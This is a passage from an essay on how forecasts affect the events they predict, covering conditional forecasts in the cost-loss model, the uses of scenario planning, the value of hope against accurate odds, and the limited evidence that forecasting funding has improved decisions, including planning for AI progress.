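A forecast about technology, unlike one about the weather, can affect what it predicts, because engineers and investors may act on it. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which the American semiconductor industry used as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Chip makers believed they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Moore himself called this "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

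The accuracy of Moore's law is therefore ambiguous evidence of forecasting skill. The prediction may have come true partly because companies spent whatever it took to keep to it. But they could only do so because the physics allowed it, and many industries have failed to follow their own published roadmaps.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. A dam might have a 30% chance of failing in the next ten years, or 2% if its owner repairs it, and the owner might pay for repairs only if an engineer publishes a forecast above 10%. Any forecast above 10% would then lead to repairs that lower the true chance to 2%, while any other forecast would leave it at 30%, so no number the engineer publishes can be accurate.

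The engineer can avoid the problem by giving two conditional forecasts, 30% without repairs and 2% with them. These are also more useful to the owner, who should repair the dam if

*C* < (chance without action − chance with action) × *L*

The simple rule is the special case in which preparing removes the whole loss. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because a forecast that gives only a 20% chance of some event is little help in judging whether a particular action would change that chance.

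A pessimist whose prediction fails can always say that the warning worked. This is sometimes true, but the excuse is credible only if the forecaster said beforehand what would happen if people acted. Ehrlich can't use it for the famines he predicted for the 1970s, because he had called them unavoidable.

### What scenarios add

Many professional futurists say that accuracy isn't their aim. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines describes forecasts as tools for getting people to think about a range of possible futures. In the 1990s Hines and two colleagues studied how science and technology might change the world by 2025. The project was supposed to influence research and development at the 18 large organizations that sponsored it. These sponsors still insisted on a best guess, so the team wrote 83 "highly probable" assumptions and 24 slightly less probable ones.

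A company that prepares for the wrong technology suffers for it later, so how a forecast turns out matters even after the company has acted on it. Hines suggests that it doesn't really matter, because clients act on a forecast, or fail to, soon after they receive it. Hines's grades from 2009 were also generous. He rated the assumption that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level "on track", while admitting that it would not come true if current trends continued.

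But the cost-loss model starts with a list of events and a fixed choice between preparing and not preparing, and the futurists are right that somebody has to think of these first. Suppose that full preparation costs 5 and that a planning exercise suggests a cheaper measure, which costs 1 and halves the loss from 10 to 5. A company that relies on the base-rate forecaster can take this measure for all hundred technologies. It pays 100 for the measures and loses 200 when 40 technologies arrive, which reduces its total cost from 400 to 300. The discriminating forecaster's better information reduced the total from 400 to 280. A new option can therefore be worth almost as much as a much better forecast.

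Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI in this way. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could likewise plan for several speeds of AI progress. Each plan would include observable signs that the plan needs rethinking, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

Governments can't prepare for every plausible scenario, and choosing among them requires at least a rough probability. Scenarios are a poor source for that probability, since working through them made Tetlock's experts overestimate how likely each one was. It seems better to use scenarios to find events and options, and to take the probabilities from base rates, trends or forecasters with good track records.

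### Hope when success is unlikely

A hopeful story can also persuade people to attempt something difficult, but sometimes an accurate forecast is reason enough to try. A project with a 5% chance of success is worth trying if success would bring in more than 20 times its cost, as long as the people paying for it can afford to fail. Taleb makes the same point about venture capital and about options with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out.

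The harder case is when the benefit goes mostly to other people. If 100 teams each have an independent 5% chance of inventing a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, but every team should expect to fail. If they all had accurate forecasts, they might all give up. Exaggerated hope could then be good for everyone else and bad for most of the people who have it. It would also attract people to projects with no real chance. An alternative is to pay the teams for trying. Track records can't show how much hope contributes, because they measure the accuracy of predictions and not effort.

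In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Horgan that by optimism he means the view that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that people can gain that knowledge. This kind of optimism is a reason to look for a cure for a disease, but it isn't a forecast of when one will be found. Someone who holds it can consistently put the chance of a cure by 2030 at 1%.

### Have forecasts improved decisions?

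Richardson's figures show what users of weather forecasts could save if they always applied the right threshold. It is much less clear whether forecasts of technology and politics have led people to make better decisions, and the public evidence is limited.

The essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. By contrast, the movement can count the hens that no longer live in cages and estimate the lives saved from malaria. The essay also complains that most of the money went to platforms and tools. Its author, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, thinks that if forecasts were so valuable, donors would mainly be paying people to answer important questions.

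The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had influenced AI companies and American national security officials, but that most details were confidential. In one public example, the 2022 tournament partly inspired a funder's call for better AI benchmarks. Participants in the tournament had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. Another reader objected that influencing a decision is not the same as improving it. The institute's head agreed and was unsure whether forecasting research would prove useful enough.

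Confidentiality is a fair explanation, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Scenario planning is no easier to assess. Tetlock's experiments measured how scenario exercises changed people's probability estimates, not whether the exercises led to better plans. Grading Hines's 107 assumptions can't show whether any sponsor chose its research projects more wisely.

A convincing test would give forecasts to some randomly chosen offices but not others, then compare the results of their decisions. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, wrote in the same discussion that she knew of no such trials but was working on one.
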